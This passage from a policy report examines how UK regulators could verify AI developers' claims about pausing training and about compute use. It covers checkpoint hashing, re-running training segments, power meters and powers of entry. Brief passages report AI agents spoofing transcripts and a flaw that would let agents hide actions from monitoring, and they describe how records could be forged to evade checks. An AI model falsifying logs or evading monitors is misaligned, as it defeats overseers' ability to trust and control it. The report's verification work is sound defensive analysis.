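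### Proving that training stopped

A claim to have stopped training needs evidence about every machine that could have continued it, including those the developer rents.

Chips are expensive, so a developer that pauses one job will usually run another on them. During the summer pause, OpenAI's clusters were presumably busy with the smaller runs and evaluations it had exempted. An inspector would therefore find the chips in use and have to establish what each job was. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that a developer could help prove it had not done a forbidden run by proving which other runs it had done. If verified jobs account for nearly all the time on every chip, little time is left for a secret one.

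A job labelled as an evaluation could be reinforcement learning. In both, a model attempts tasks and software scores the results, but in reinforcement learning the training software then uses the scores to change the model's weights. An inspector could take a digital fingerprint of the weights before and after a supposed evaluation, and if the fingerprints matched, that copy of the model had not changed. However, the developer could save the attempts and scores and train on them after the pause. Whether that would break a promise to stop training depends on how the developer worded the promise, so a regulator would do better to agree a definition of training before the pause begins.

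### The records of a run

At each step of training, the software feeds the model a batch of data, calculates how to reduce its errors, and adjusts the weights slightly. A large run may take hundreds of thousands of steps and leaves several kinds of record.

The code sets out the procedure, and a configuration file gives the settings, such as the model's size and how far each step may move the weights. Data lists identify the material in each batch and the order it came in. The loss curve plots the model's error during training. It normally falls steeply and then flattens, with a jump where something went wrong or someone changed the settings. The run also leaves checkpoints and scheduler records.

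A loss curve is easy to forge because it is only a list of numbers, and anyone who has seen a few could invent a convincing one. A checkpoint is harder to forge because the file has to behave like a partly trained model. Combining the records gives the best evidence, because someone with a checkpoint, the code, the configuration and the next batches of data can repeat the next part of the training and check whether it produces the next checkpoint.

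### Re-running part of a declared run

Shavit's proposal built on proof of learning, an earlier method in which a trainer logs checkpoints and a verifier reruns part of the logged training. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory, and the developer would keep a transcript of each run, with its data, settings and checkpoints. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and ask the developer for the transcript that explained each snapshot.

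Later in 2023, Choi and colleagues defined the related problem of "proof of training data". *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) applies two conditions from their work. Running the declared job must produce the claimed result, and it must be infeasible to produce such a declaration without running the job.

A check begins during the training run. At regular intervals, the developer computes a cryptographic hash of its latest checkpoint. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing a single weight would produce a completely different string, and nobody can work out the weights from the string. The developer sends the hash to the regulator and keeps the checkpoint. This commits the developer to that checkpoint, because the hash of any file substituted later would not match.

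The inspector then picks random segments of the run, each covering the stretch from one checkpoint to the next. The inspector must pick them after the developer has made its commitment, or the developer could do honest work only where it expected a check. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues' *SciCheck* (2026) takes its random numbers from a source that does not exist until the developer has committed, such as the next entry on a public blockchain.

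For each chosen segment, the developer produces the opening checkpoint and the inspector confirms its hash. The checkpoint must include the optimiser state, the running record the training software uses to adjust each step. The inspector loads the checkpoint, reruns the training on the same batches in the same order, and compares the result with the closing checkpoint.

The two will rarely match exactly. Chips round numbers as they calculate, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Nguyen and colleagues therefore allow a tolerance relative to how far the weights moved:

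relative error = distance between re-run and committed weights ÷ distance the weights moved in the segment

If the weights moved by 10 units and the re-run ended 0.02 units from the committed checkpoint, the relative error would be 0.2 per cent. The inspector would compare this with the errors from re-running honestly reported segments. A fixed limit on the distance would work badly late in training, when the weights move so little that a checkpoint from the wrong place might be close enough to pass.

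Recent work has revised parts of this method. *OVIG* (2026) starts each interval where the previous one ended, so a developer cannot leave a gap between them. It re-runs an interval on different hardware and compares gradients (the directions in which training would push the weights next) at the two end points. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) saves the state of some parts of a model more often, because their calculations do not repeat reliably.

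Nguyen and colleagues tested their version on 2,700 runs of three small types of neural network. Some runs were honest, while others involved tampered training, mislabelled data or fabrication. The method wrongly rejected between 0 and 4.4 per cent of honest runs, depending on the type of network. Its statistical check on the training records could not distinguish honest runs from fabricated ones that replayed genuine statistics, and only re-running segments of the training exposed these fabrications.

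These networks had between 100,000 and 500,000 parameters (individual weights). A model with 500 billion would be at least a million times larger and would run across thousands of chips, so there would be many more opportunities for rounding differences and hardware faults. The results support the principle but give little idea of what tolerance a frontier run would need. Since even the small tests rejected some honest runs, a regulator should treat a failed check as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a lie.

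### How many segments to check

The chance of catching at least one false segment follows the same formula as the sample of monitored sessions:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share of segments that are false)^(number checked)

The table shows how quickly the chance falls as the false share gets smaller. It assumes that a re-run always detects a false segment and that the run has a very large number of segments.

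| Share of segments that are false | Chance that 300 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | Almost 100 per cent | 29 |
| 1 per cent | 95 per cent | 299 |
| 0.1 per cent | 26 per cent | 2,995 |

The length of the run hardly affects the number of checks, so checking a long run takes a relatively small share of its original compute. Suppose a developer used 10,000 chips for 90 days and divided the run into 10,000 segments. Re-running 300 of them would take 3 per cent of the original compute, or about 2.7 days on the same cluster. If the run were divided into 100,000 segments, re-running 300 would take about six and a half hours.

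Shorter segments mean more checkpoints to store. At 10 terabytes each, 100,000 checkpoints would need a million terabytes. The developer could save every tenth checkpoint and recreate the rest when necessary, a trade-off that *Trusting What You Cannot See* describes. An inspector would then have to re-run five and a half segments on average to check one. Nguyen and colleagues save storage by drawing the sample during the run, so that the developer can delete the checkpoints nobody will need. But they acknowledge that if a fixed number of draws is revealed bit by bit, a developer that knew the inspector had used most of them would have less reason to fear being caught near the end of the run.

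Random checks are poor at finding a single large deception. A developer could train a model honestly for a month, replace it with a better one that it had trained in secret, then continue honestly. Only the segment containing the switch would be false, and checking 300 of 10,000 segments would have a 3 per cent chance of finding it. Choi and colleagues suggested also applying tests that need little computation to every segment. One such test might measure how far the weights moved between checkpoints, because a switch to another model would probably show up as a huge jump.

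An inspector can also check the weights on either side of a pause. If OpenAI had committed to its checkpoints in September, an inspector could have compared the hash of the last one before the pause with the hash of the checkpoint that OpenAI loaded on 1 October. If the hashes matched, the resumed run did not start from weights that had been secretly trained during the pause. This check needs no re-run, and it would be a good first request.

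### Runs that nobody declared

All of these checks cover only runs the developer has declared. An inspector could check every segment of a declared run and find nothing wrong while the developer hid another run on a rented cluster, much as Iraq hid its enrichment programme from nuclear inspectors.

Shavit's chip snapshots would help inspectors, because a snapshot that matched no declared run would be evidence of a hidden one. The snapshots would depend on hardware security features that many of the hundreds of thousands of chips sold by 2023 lacked. Governments would also need to track chip sales so that a developer could not keep some chips out of the sample.

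A secret training run can leave traces in a declared model if the developer uses it to improve that model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists some conditions that would make this harder. The starting weights should be verifiably random, so that the developer cannot start from a model it has already trained. The order of the data should also be random, to limit the developer's ability to choose batches that push a forged run towards the result it wants. The performance of the checkpoints should follow scaling laws, the fairly regular pattern in which errors fall as compute increases. A model that performed far better than its declared compute would predict might have had extra training, or the developer might have improved its methods.

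None of this would reveal a secret model that had no connection to a declared one. To look for such a model, an inspector would have to compare the developer's total available compute with the compute its declared jobs used.

### What a "sample" of a training run would be

Safety inspectors can take samples of articles and substances, but a training run is neither. A new law would have to define what an inspector could sample, and the definition could cover three quite different things.

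A checkpoint is the closest equivalent to a physical sample. Specialists can use it to identify the model, test its behaviour and start a re-run. HSE divides a physical sample so that the company can dispute the official analysis. With a checkpoint, the regulator could keep only the hash, while the developer kept the file under a legal duty to preserve it. Both sides could then test the same file later and know that nobody had altered it, and the regulator would not hold a copy that someone could steal. To guard against loss, the developer could store a second, encrypted copy on its premises, with the key split so that neither side could open it alone.

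A log extract, such as the scheduler's entries for the last ten days of September, is small and would do much less harm if it leaked, so the regulator could take a copy and leave the original with the developer. The inspector should watch the engineer extract the entries. A hash of the full log, taken at the same time, would make later changes detectable.

Re-running a segment of the training run is a test that the inspector carries out on a sample. The inspector would take away the result, the hashes of the checkpoints, and a note of the software and hardware used. A power to collect material would not be enough, so the law would need to authorise the test itself, as the CMA's power to require demonstrations does in digital markets.

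The developer's data centre would be the safest place for a re-run. In the example of a 90-day run with 10,000 segments, one segment would take about 13 minutes on the full cluster, or a little over two hours on a tenth of it if the model fitted there. But an inspector could not simply rely on the developer's machines, because software on them could skip the calculation and return the checkpoint the inspector expected.

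The inspector could reduce this risk by picking the chips at random and installing verification software that both sides had examined. Engineers would disconnect those machines from every network, load the checkpoint, and run the segment while the inspector watched. They would then wipe the machines and keep only the result. The developer would need to trust that the inspector's software did not copy the weights, and the inspector would need to trust the hardware. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with the operator's instruments, and manage it with calibration checks and seals. An AI inspector could first re-run a segment of a known public model's training to check that the machines gave the correct result.

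For an American developer, this data centre would probably be in the United States, where a British inspector has no right of entry. Moving the checkpoint to Britain for the test would defeat the purpose of keeping the weights in place, and might need American permission. The developer could invite the inspector to the American site, or British law could require the re-run as a condition of an approval the developer wanted.

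### Reinforcement learning and forged records

Both of OpenAI's pauses affected reinforcement learning, which is harder to re-run than pre-training. In pre-training the data exist before the run starts, so a list of batches is enough to repeat a segment. In reinforcement learning the model produces much of its own training data by attempting tasks. Its output is partly random, and it may run code or use a search tool whose results differ the next day. Many attempts run at once, and the order in which they finish can affect which ones the software uses next. A developer that re-ran a segment honestly could therefore get different attempts and noticeably different weights.

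One answer would be for the developer to save every attempt with its score, and for the inspector to re-run only the step that turns these into new weights, which uses the same kind of arithmetic as pre-training. The inspector could separately re-score a sample of the attempts and use the committed checkpoint to calculate how likely the model was to have produced them. Attempts that the model would almost never write would suggest that someone had inserted them. This method is plausible, but the experiments in *SciCheck* did not involve reinforcement learning, and a regulator would need trials on much larger models before relying on it.

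The saved attempts would also have to be genuine. OpenAI's agents produced spoofed transcripts during the Hugging Face attack. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. Sending hashes of the attempts to a regulator every few minutes would stop anyone rewriting them later, but it would not help if an agent falsified a record before the software hashed it.

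The compute needed is a more manageable problem. In the small tests, Nguyen and colleagues found that verification took between 1.5 and 2.3 times the compute of training the model again, which no regulator could manage for a frontier model. Most of that compute went on a complete reference run by the verifier. The spot-checks took less than 1.5 seconds for each submitted run and provided most of the ability to detect the kinds of cheating tested. An AI regulator could skip the reference run, but it would lose some ability to detect subtle tampering.

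A developer that made no commitments at the time could forge records afterwards. Research on proof of learning has shown that a cheat can construct a log that passes a re-execution check with less computation than honest training requires. OpenAI mentioned no such commitments in its posts of 18 August and 1 September. An inspector checking the summer pause today would therefore have to rely on scheduler records, cloud bills, backups and interviews, and look for contradictions between them.

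Recording hashes is the easiest part to introduce, because the software is free and already in wide use. A developer could send the regulator a hash of its latest checkpoint on the day it announced a pause, and another when it resumed. Re-running segments of pre-training still needs trials at scale. Taking snapshots from inside the chips depends on manufacturers and on replacing or modifying hardware already in use.

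## Checking a claim about compute usage

It is easiest to compare a developer's declared compute with what its chips could have done when the chips are in a British data centre, where an inspector can see them in person. Isambard-AI, a publicly funded supercomputer in Bristol, is a convenient example because its design is public, though nobody suspects its operators of hiding anything.

### A 90-day run in Bristol

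Compute usage is usually estimated as number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time. *Isambard-AI* (2024), a paper on the supercomputer's design, lists 168 Nvidia Grace-Hopper chips in the first phase and 5,280 in the second, a total of 5,448.

Nvidia advertises a peak speed of about 2 × 10^15 operations per second for each chip in 16-bit arithmetic, which is widely used in training. But that figure assumes "sparsity", a technique that skips half the multiplications and that developers rarely use when they train large models. Without sparsity, the peak is about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second.

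Chips fall well short of their peak in practice because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Meta reported achieving between 38 and 43 per cent when it trained its Llama 3.1 model on about 16,000 similar chips in 2024, so 40 per cent is a reasonable assumption. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, and the total is:

5,448 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP

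| Share of peak achieved | Total after 90 days | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 72 days |
| 40 per cent | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 54 days |
| 50 per cent | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 43 days |

The last column matters because the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer then has extra duties. A 90-day run on the whole of Isambard-AI would pass that threshold at any of these rates. A 60-day run would reach only 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP at 30 per cent of peak, but 1.4 × 10^25 at 50 per cent. A developer could therefore appear to stay below the threshold by misreporting only the share of peak.

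Training the largest models takes far more computing than this. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, released in 2025. Isambard-AI would need more than seven years to do that much computing at 40 per cent of its peak speed. Training the leading models of 2026 may well have taken more, but their developers seldom publish a figure.

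An inspector also has to know which number format a job used. Isambard-AI's advertised speed of 21 × 10^18 operations per second is about four times the combined peak used in this calculation, because the advertised figure is for 8-bit arithmetic with sparsity. Some developers now do part of their training in 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the ordinary peak. The configuration file for the run should show the format.

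The model itself provides a second estimate that does not depend on the chips at all. For pre-training, a common approximation is:

compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. For each token, training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter, about two to process the token and four to work out how to correct the model. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 7 trillion tokens would therefore take about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer had declared half that amount, the inspector would ask it to explain the difference.

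The size of a checkpoint gives a good estimate of the number of parameters. The number of tokens comes from the developer's data lists, which an inspector could test by re-running parts of the training. Estimating training compute from these two numbers requires an adjustment for models that use only some of their parameters for each token, and it works poorly for reinforcement learning.

### Cross-checks and their gaps

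Several other records can support or contradict the developer's figures. Each is incomplete, but a false figure would have to match all of them to go undetected.

| Evidence | What it helps to establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase records | How many chips the owner bought, and when | Rented or second-hand chips, and whether the new ones ever reached this site |
| Serial numbers | That particular chips are present | Chips in a building that nobody declared |
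| Power meters | Roughly how many chips were busy | Which jobs they were doing |
| Network traffic | Whether data moved between groups of chips, or left the site | The content of encrypted traffic, and data that someone carried out on a disk |
| Cloud invoices | How many hours of chip time a customer rented | The customer's own chips, and accounts in another company's name |
| On-chip counters | How hard each chip worked | Periods when the operator reset the counters or altered the software that reads them |

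An inspector could take a random sample of serial numbers from the cabinets and compare them with the seller's list. Recent Nvidia chips also hold a secret key for signing messages, and the signature proves a chip's identity without an engineer having to open the cabinet. It does not prove where the chip is, so the inspector still has a good reason to visit.

Electricity use is difficult to hide. Isambard-AI's designers expected it to draw less than 5 megawatts (MW), or roughly 0.9 kilowatts per chip, including each chip's share of the surrounding equipment. Suppose the operator of a similar machine said it had used only 2,000 chips for 90 days. Those chips would need about 1.8 MW. If the meter had recorded an average of 4.5 MW, the other 2.7 MW would be enough to run 3,000 more chips.

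The inspector must know what the meter covers, because a meter at the site boundary also records the electricity used for cooling and lighting. Engineers measure this overhead by dividing the site's total power by the power that reaches the computers. According to the market-research company DC Byte (2026), the British government wants large new data centres to achieve a ratio of 1.3 or lower. At 1.3, a site that draws 6.5 MW supplies 5 MW to its computers, and an inspector who ignored the difference would overestimate the number of chips by 30 per cent.

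A developer can also declare the correct total FLOP for a run and still hide another job. Half of Isambard-AI's chips working at 50 per cent of peak do as much computing as all of them working at 25 per cent. A developer could run a declared job efficiently on 2,724 chips, report it as an inefficient job on all 5,448, and use the rest of the machine for something else.

Counters on each chip could expose this if the inspector reads the right ones. The "utilisation" shown by standard monitoring tools is the share of time in which the chip was doing any work, so it can read 100 per cent while the chip achieves a small fraction of its peak performance. Counters for the circuits that multiply matrices, which perform most of the computation in AI, give a much better indication.

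Researchers have looked for ways to rely less on the operator's own software. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent approaches. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The devices could include network taps, which record traffic on the cables, and analogue sensors, which estimate computing activity from physical signals such as power use. An operator who had altered the on-chip counters would also have to defeat a sensor that the chips' software could not reach.

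Much of this technology has yet to be built or tested against determined attempts to cheat. The research also deals with a harder problem, in which one government suspects another of cheating but cannot send in officials with a search warrant or threaten the engineers with prosecution. A British regulator could do both at a British site if Parliament gave it the powers, so it could begin by checking meters, invoices and serial numbers while the technology is developed and tested.

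In October 2026 the government promised to give details of its support for AI verification within months (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026) reported that Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said Britain could draw on its heritage in semiconductor design. Tamper-resistant monitoring devices would be a sensible use of that expertise.

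### Training a model or serving its users

An exact total would still not show what the computing was for. Training a model and answering users' questions both consist mostly of multiplying large matrices, and the same chips can do either. Serving a popular model over its lifetime can take more computing than training it.

Pre-training a model and serving users leave different patterns of power use and network traffic. In pre-training, thousands of chips work in step and exchange large amounts of data after each adjustment to the weights, so their power use tends to rise and fall together. Serving users involves smaller groups of chips, and each group works independently. Demand often follows the working day, and the answers are sent out of the building. An inspector with a network tap and a fast power meter could often tell the two activities apart.

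Training by reinforcement learning can look much like serving users, because the chips may spend most of their time generating attempts at tasks, though the output goes to the training software. Agents that work inside the company cause a similar problem, since their traffic may also never leave the developer's network. To separate these uses, the inspector would have to find out where each job's output went, which again means relying on scheduler records and the people who labelled the jobs.

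How a developer labels its computing could decide whether a model passes a legal threshold. Suppose a developer used all of Isambard-AI for 90 days and said that a third of the computing was for training and the rest for serving users. The training would total about 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU's threshold. But if half of the supposed serving was attempts for reinforcement learning, and these counted as training, the total would be about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, although the power meter reading and chip count would be unchanged.

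Some jobs may have nothing to do with AI, since scientists can use the same chips to model the climate or the behaviour of molecules. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats checking such work in AI data centres as a separate task. An inspector could ask for the software and re-run a sample of these jobs, but a university or company might have good reasons to keep its research confidential.

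### Security inspections under regulation 16

The closest British power to an inspection of this kind is in the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018. They require providers of some digital services, and of essential services such as electricity, water and health care, to manage risks to their computer systems and report serious incidents. According to the government factsheet *Summary of the Bill*, there are twelve regulators, each responsible for particular sectors or services.

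Regulation 16 lets a regulator inspect a company to verify that it is complying, without first suspecting a breach. The regulator can use its own staff, appoint someone else, or direct a provider of essential services to appoint an inspector whom the regulator approves. The company pays the reasonable costs. An inspector can:

- enter business premises at a reasonable time, though not a private home;
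- order the company to preserve relevant material, including information it holds remotely;
- require access to documents and equipment, and copy or remove them;
- take statements from anyone;
- carry out tests, or direct the company to do so.

This is very close to what an inspector of AI compute would need. The powers to order tests and to preserve remote records would both be useful in a data centre, and neither requires persuading a judge that somebody has lied.

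The regulations already apply to part of the AI business. The Information Commissioner is the NIS regulator for cloud computing services, online marketplaces and search engines (ICO, *Information Commissioner’s Response to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, 2025). A large company that rents AI chips to customers in Britain could well count as a cloud service, in which case the ICO could inspect it today.

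But the purpose of that inspection would be to check the security of the service. An ICO inspector could ask whether the company had an accurate list of its equipment, because unlisted machines are hard to protect. The inspector could also ask who had administrators' passwords and how the company would detect an intruder. It would normally be irrelevant whether a customer had used 10,000 chips for training or for a chatbot. A regulator could not use regulation 16 to audit customers' workloads unless Parliament widened the purpose.

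### Data centres in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Data-centre operators that only provide space, power and cooling are mostly outside the NIS Regulations at present. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would cover them, along with companies that manage other organisations' IT. It would also let regulators designate "critical suppliers" to the companies they already regulate.

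As introduced, the Bill covers data centres with a rated IT load of at least 1 MW, meaning their computing equipment can draw that much power. The threshold is 10 MW if the owner runs the data centre solely for its own business. Ofcom would be the working regulator. The maximum fine would rise to £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

These thresholds do not fit AI training very well. A developer could build a data centre just below 10 MW for its own use and fill it with about 11,000 chips like those in Bristol. Running at 40 per cent of peak performance, the chips could pass 10^25 FLOP in about four weeks, yet the site would be too small for the Bill to cover. Isambard-AI is well above 1 MW and well below 10 MW, so whether the Bill covers it might depend on whether the university that runs it is providing a service to others.

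Narayan defended the use of capacity when MPs examined the Bill in committee. He said capacity stood in for how essential a data centre was, and that the rules on critical suppliers would partly cover smaller sites that essential services depended on, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026). That approach makes sense for a site that holds hospital records, but it would not cover a small site used only to train a model, because no essential service would stop if that site lost power.

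The government's case for including data centres was also about continuity. A minister told the Lords that data centres had become critical to nearly all economic activity and public services, and mentioned NHS patient records and financial systems (Hansard).

Inspections may also be infrequent. At an earlier committee sitting, an MP told witnesses from the regulators that some in industry worried about low levels of enforcement under the existing regulations, and asked how Ofcom would find the capacity for its larger role (Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Second sitting)*).

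The government introduced the Bill in November 2025. The Commons passed it on 16 June 2026, and the Lords examined it in committee on 1 and 3 September, according to UK Parliament. On 1 December, Downing Street was still promising to pass it, and said another government amendment would commit ministers to review whether the rules should cover government services.

### The amendments on AI

The Bill said little about AI for most of its passage. In June the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed "last-resort" powers over data centres and AI models, which would have applied when an AI system used or deployed by a data centre helped to cause a security emergency. The Commons had made no decision on the proposal by 3 June (Sobel (2026), in *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*). A power to stop a dangerous system is different from a power to measure what a data centre has been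 computing.

On 12 October the government said it would consider changing the Bill to deal with AI systems that escape human control. Narayan told Parliament the same day that Britain could not rely solely on developers to assess and manage the risks (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, replied that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

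A week later the government tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Further regulations and a consultation with industry are to supply the detail.

Commentators disagree about how far the new clause goes. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models. If an energy company or data centre used a model, she writes, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier under the Bill. Miller, in *Cyber security*, thinks the clause is too weak. He says it would let the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight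 or control" of an AI agent, but companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all. When MPs debated the change, Dame Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would capture, and he said he might have to write to her.

Both writers have a point of view. Smith is mainly concerned that regulation will delay British access to American models, and Miller is chief technology officer of a company that monitors AI agents. Their accounts may also be compatible, because a clause can cover many companies but be triggered by only a few kinds of event.

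On either account, the clause would be a poor basis for routine checks on compute. If an agent had escaped from a developer's systems and attacked a hospital, an inspector would have good reason to ask which chips it had run on and for how long. But a developer that had only published an improbable figure for a training run would not have caused an incident. Later regulations could provide for more, but their purpose would still have to fit the Act.

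### The stock of AI compute in Britain

No official count of the AI chips in Britain appears to be public, and electricity use gives only a rough idea of how many there are. The government estimates that the country will need 6 gigawatts (GW) of AI data-centre capacity by 2030, according to Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026). That is about three times the capacity of all its data centres today, so the current total must be around 2 GW, most of it not built for AI. Isambard-AI uses less than 5 megawatts, at most about 0.25% of that total.

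Much of the planned capacity may arrive late or not at all. In October 2026 Microsoft pulled out of a deal for a £2 billion AI data centre at Loughton in Essex, reportedly because the site might not get enough power until the early to mid-2030s. Plans announced in 2025 were for the centre to hold about 23,000 Nvidia chips, more than four times as many as Isambard-AI has, and of a faster type. DC Byte classes 73 per cent of British data-centre capacity as in early development.

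The government published a Data Centre Covenant alongside the October Budget to speed up building. Data centres that it judges "strategic" can move towards the front of the queue for a grid connection if they pass five tests. The security test includes sharing information with the government and the National Cyber Security Centre. Ministers could use this to ask for chip inventories and electricity readings before any new inspection law existed. However, the Covenant is voluntary, the government has not yet settled what "strategic" means, and none of the five tests mentions disclosing what customers train.

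Very little frontier training probably takes place in Britain. Developers do not usually publish where each run takes place, so this is an inference from the size of the machines and from the government's view that the country relies almost entirely on data centres overseas. An inspector at a British site today would be more likely to find research experiments, smaller models and chips that serve British customers. To check the compute behind a frontier model, the inspector would need records from servers abroad.

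This could change if the larger sites go ahead. A single 100 MW data centre could power about 110,000 chips of the kind in Bristol. Running at 40 per cent of peak, they could match Epoch's compute estimate for Grok 4 in a little over four months, and newer chips would do it faster.

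## How the regimes compare and what an AI inspection law would need

British regulators between them already hold nearly every power an AI inspector would need, but no regulator holds them all. The table covers the CMA's powers in competition cases and Ofcom's in online safety.

| | HSE | ONR | CMA | ICO | Ofcom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Routine enforcement of safety law | Routine regulation of nuclear activity | Suspected breach | Routine for an audit, suspicion for an interview | Routine for notices, visits and audits, suspicion for a search |
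| Court warrant | Not needed | Needed only for a home, unless there is danger | Needed to search or force entry | Needed to search | Needed to search |
| Notice of a visit | None required | None required, though ONR announces most visits | Two working days without a warrant, but none for a suspected company | Usually seven days, including before a warrant application | Usually seven days without a warrant |
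| Remote data | Staff must help with systems they control | Any computer used with a relevant document | Anything accessible from the premises, and some records held abroad | Anything staff can view from the premises | A live view of software in operation |
| Compelled answers | From anyone with relevant information | From anyone with relevant information | From anyone, during an investigation | From current and former staff, after suspicion | From certain people connected with the company |
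| Seizure | Dangerous items | Dangerous items, or items that matter for nuclear security | Documents and devices, under a warrant | Documents and devices, under a warrant | Documents and devices, under a warrant |
| Expertise | General inspectors, who can bring specialists | Nuclear specialists and permanent site inspectors | Investigators and computer specialists | Data-protection staff, and outside experts at the company's expense | Online safety staff, and outside experts |

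HSE inspectors can enter a building most easily, but CMA officers with a warrant can do more with the computers inside it. ONR's powers come closest to what an AI regulator would want, although they rely on a licensing system that AI developers are not subject to.

### Standing inspection and searches after suspicion

HSE and ONR inspectors visit companies because of the kind of work the companies do, while the CMA searches companies it suspects of wrongdoing. The ICO and Ofcom can do both.

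A regulator with a standing right of inspection can confirm that an honest developer told the truth. Officers conducting a search look for evidence of a particular breach, so if they find nothing, the public learns little about whether the company's other statements were accurate. Routine inspections also involve no accusation. Few people would conclude from an HSE inspection that a factory had broken the law, but news of a search at an AI developer could damage the company before anyone had read any of its logs.

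Standing inspection is the best way to check claims about internal deployment, because permissions and monitoring settings change from week to week. A search would be most useful if a staff member had reported that managers were hiding an exception.

If a developer claims that training has stopped, the regulator could check most of that claim by demanding scheduler entries and checkpoint hashes in writing and visiting occasionally. A search becomes valuable once there is evidence that the developer left a cluster out of its reply.

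To check what a developer says about its compute, the regulator should start with notices to chip sellers, cloud providers and electricity suppliers, then use routine visits to the data centre to resolve any discrepancies. It would use warrants mainly for undeclared premises.

### A duty to inspect against

An HSE inspector compares a workplace with safety law, and an ONR inspector compares a plant with its safety case. An inspector of AI developers would have very little to compare them against. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told a UK parliamentary committee, in published evidence, that "very few rules" apply to the development, fine-tuning, hosting, selling or buying of AI. A developer that runs an unmonitored model in-house breaks no specific rule. No general law requires the developer's public account of its monitoring to be true either, unless the account misleads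 people such as investors or customers.

A power of entry would also be legally awkward without a duty of some kind, because a court would ask what the AI inspector was there to enforce.

One option is to ban false statements, as California did in a 2025 law, SB 53. It prohibits developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. But SB 53 creates no inspectors to examine developers' records, so California has little means of checking whether their statements are true.

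A ban on false statements would also encourage companies to use vague words, such as OpenAI's "limited" access, that are almost impossible to prove false. An inspector would find it much easier to check a number that the law had required the company to give. Parliament could therefore require developers above a certain size to declare, in a standard form:

- each advanced model in internal use, how many people and automated accounts can reach it, and what share of its sessions the company monitors;
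- the start, pause and end of each large training run, with a hash of the checkpoint at each point;
- the compute used for each of those runs, with the number of chips, the number format and the share of peak performance achieved.

Knowingly or recklessly making a false declaration would be an offence. Recklessness is included because AI agents can falsify logs, and a manager who signed a declaration without checking the logs could otherwise claim in defence to have believed it. The law should also forbid a developer from contradicting its declarations in public, and require it to correct honest mistakes promptly, so that minor errors lead to a correction instead of a criminal investigation.

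### Human rights and the rules on powers of entry

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, the home and correspondence. The European Court of Human Rights extended this protection to a lawyer's office in *Niemietz v Germany* (1992), though it said states might have more freedom to interfere with business premises than with homes. In *Société Colas Est v France* (2002), it held that companies have Article 8 rights too. French officials investigating suspected collusion among road builders had searched the companies' offices and seized documents without a judge's authority, and the Court found the law gave too little protection against abuse.

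The Court does not always require a warrant, but it looks closely at the other safeguards when there is none. In *Delta Pekárny v Czech Republic* (2014), competition officials had inspected a bakery company without a court's prior approval, and no court could properly review afterwards whether the inspection had been necessary. The Court found a violation.

*Bernh Larsen Holding v Norway* (2013) is more encouraging for an AI regulator. Norwegian tax officials had demanded a copy of an entire server that several companies shared. The Court accepted this, partly because the companies could complain and the copy stayed sealed while the authorities considered the complaint. British law could use the same method for a developer's logs. The inspector would take a sealed copy on the day of the visit, so nobody could delete the evidence, and a tribunal would hear and decide any dispute before anyone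 opened the copy.

Any interference with Article 8 rights must also be proportionate. Under the UK Supreme Court's usual test, from *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013), a court asks whether the aim is important enough to justify limiting a right, whether the measure is rationally connected to that aim, whether a less intrusive measure would have worked, and whether the measure strikes a fair balance overall. An inspector who wanted to enter an office to check a compute total could struggle to show that no less intrusive measure would have worked, since a letter to the cloud provider might have been enough. A visit to check whether a monitor covered every route to a model would be easier to justify, because that requires watching the system work and talking to the people who use it.

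British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament for breaching the Convention, but they can declare it incompatible. They can also rule that an inspector used a lawful power unlawfully.

The Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 adds domestic rules on powers of entry. Parliament passed it partly because of concern about how many there were, and a government review later counted more than 1,200. The Act lets ministers repeal unnecessary powers or add safeguards to them. Officials must also take into account a code of practice made under the Act, in force since 2015, unless a more specific code applies.

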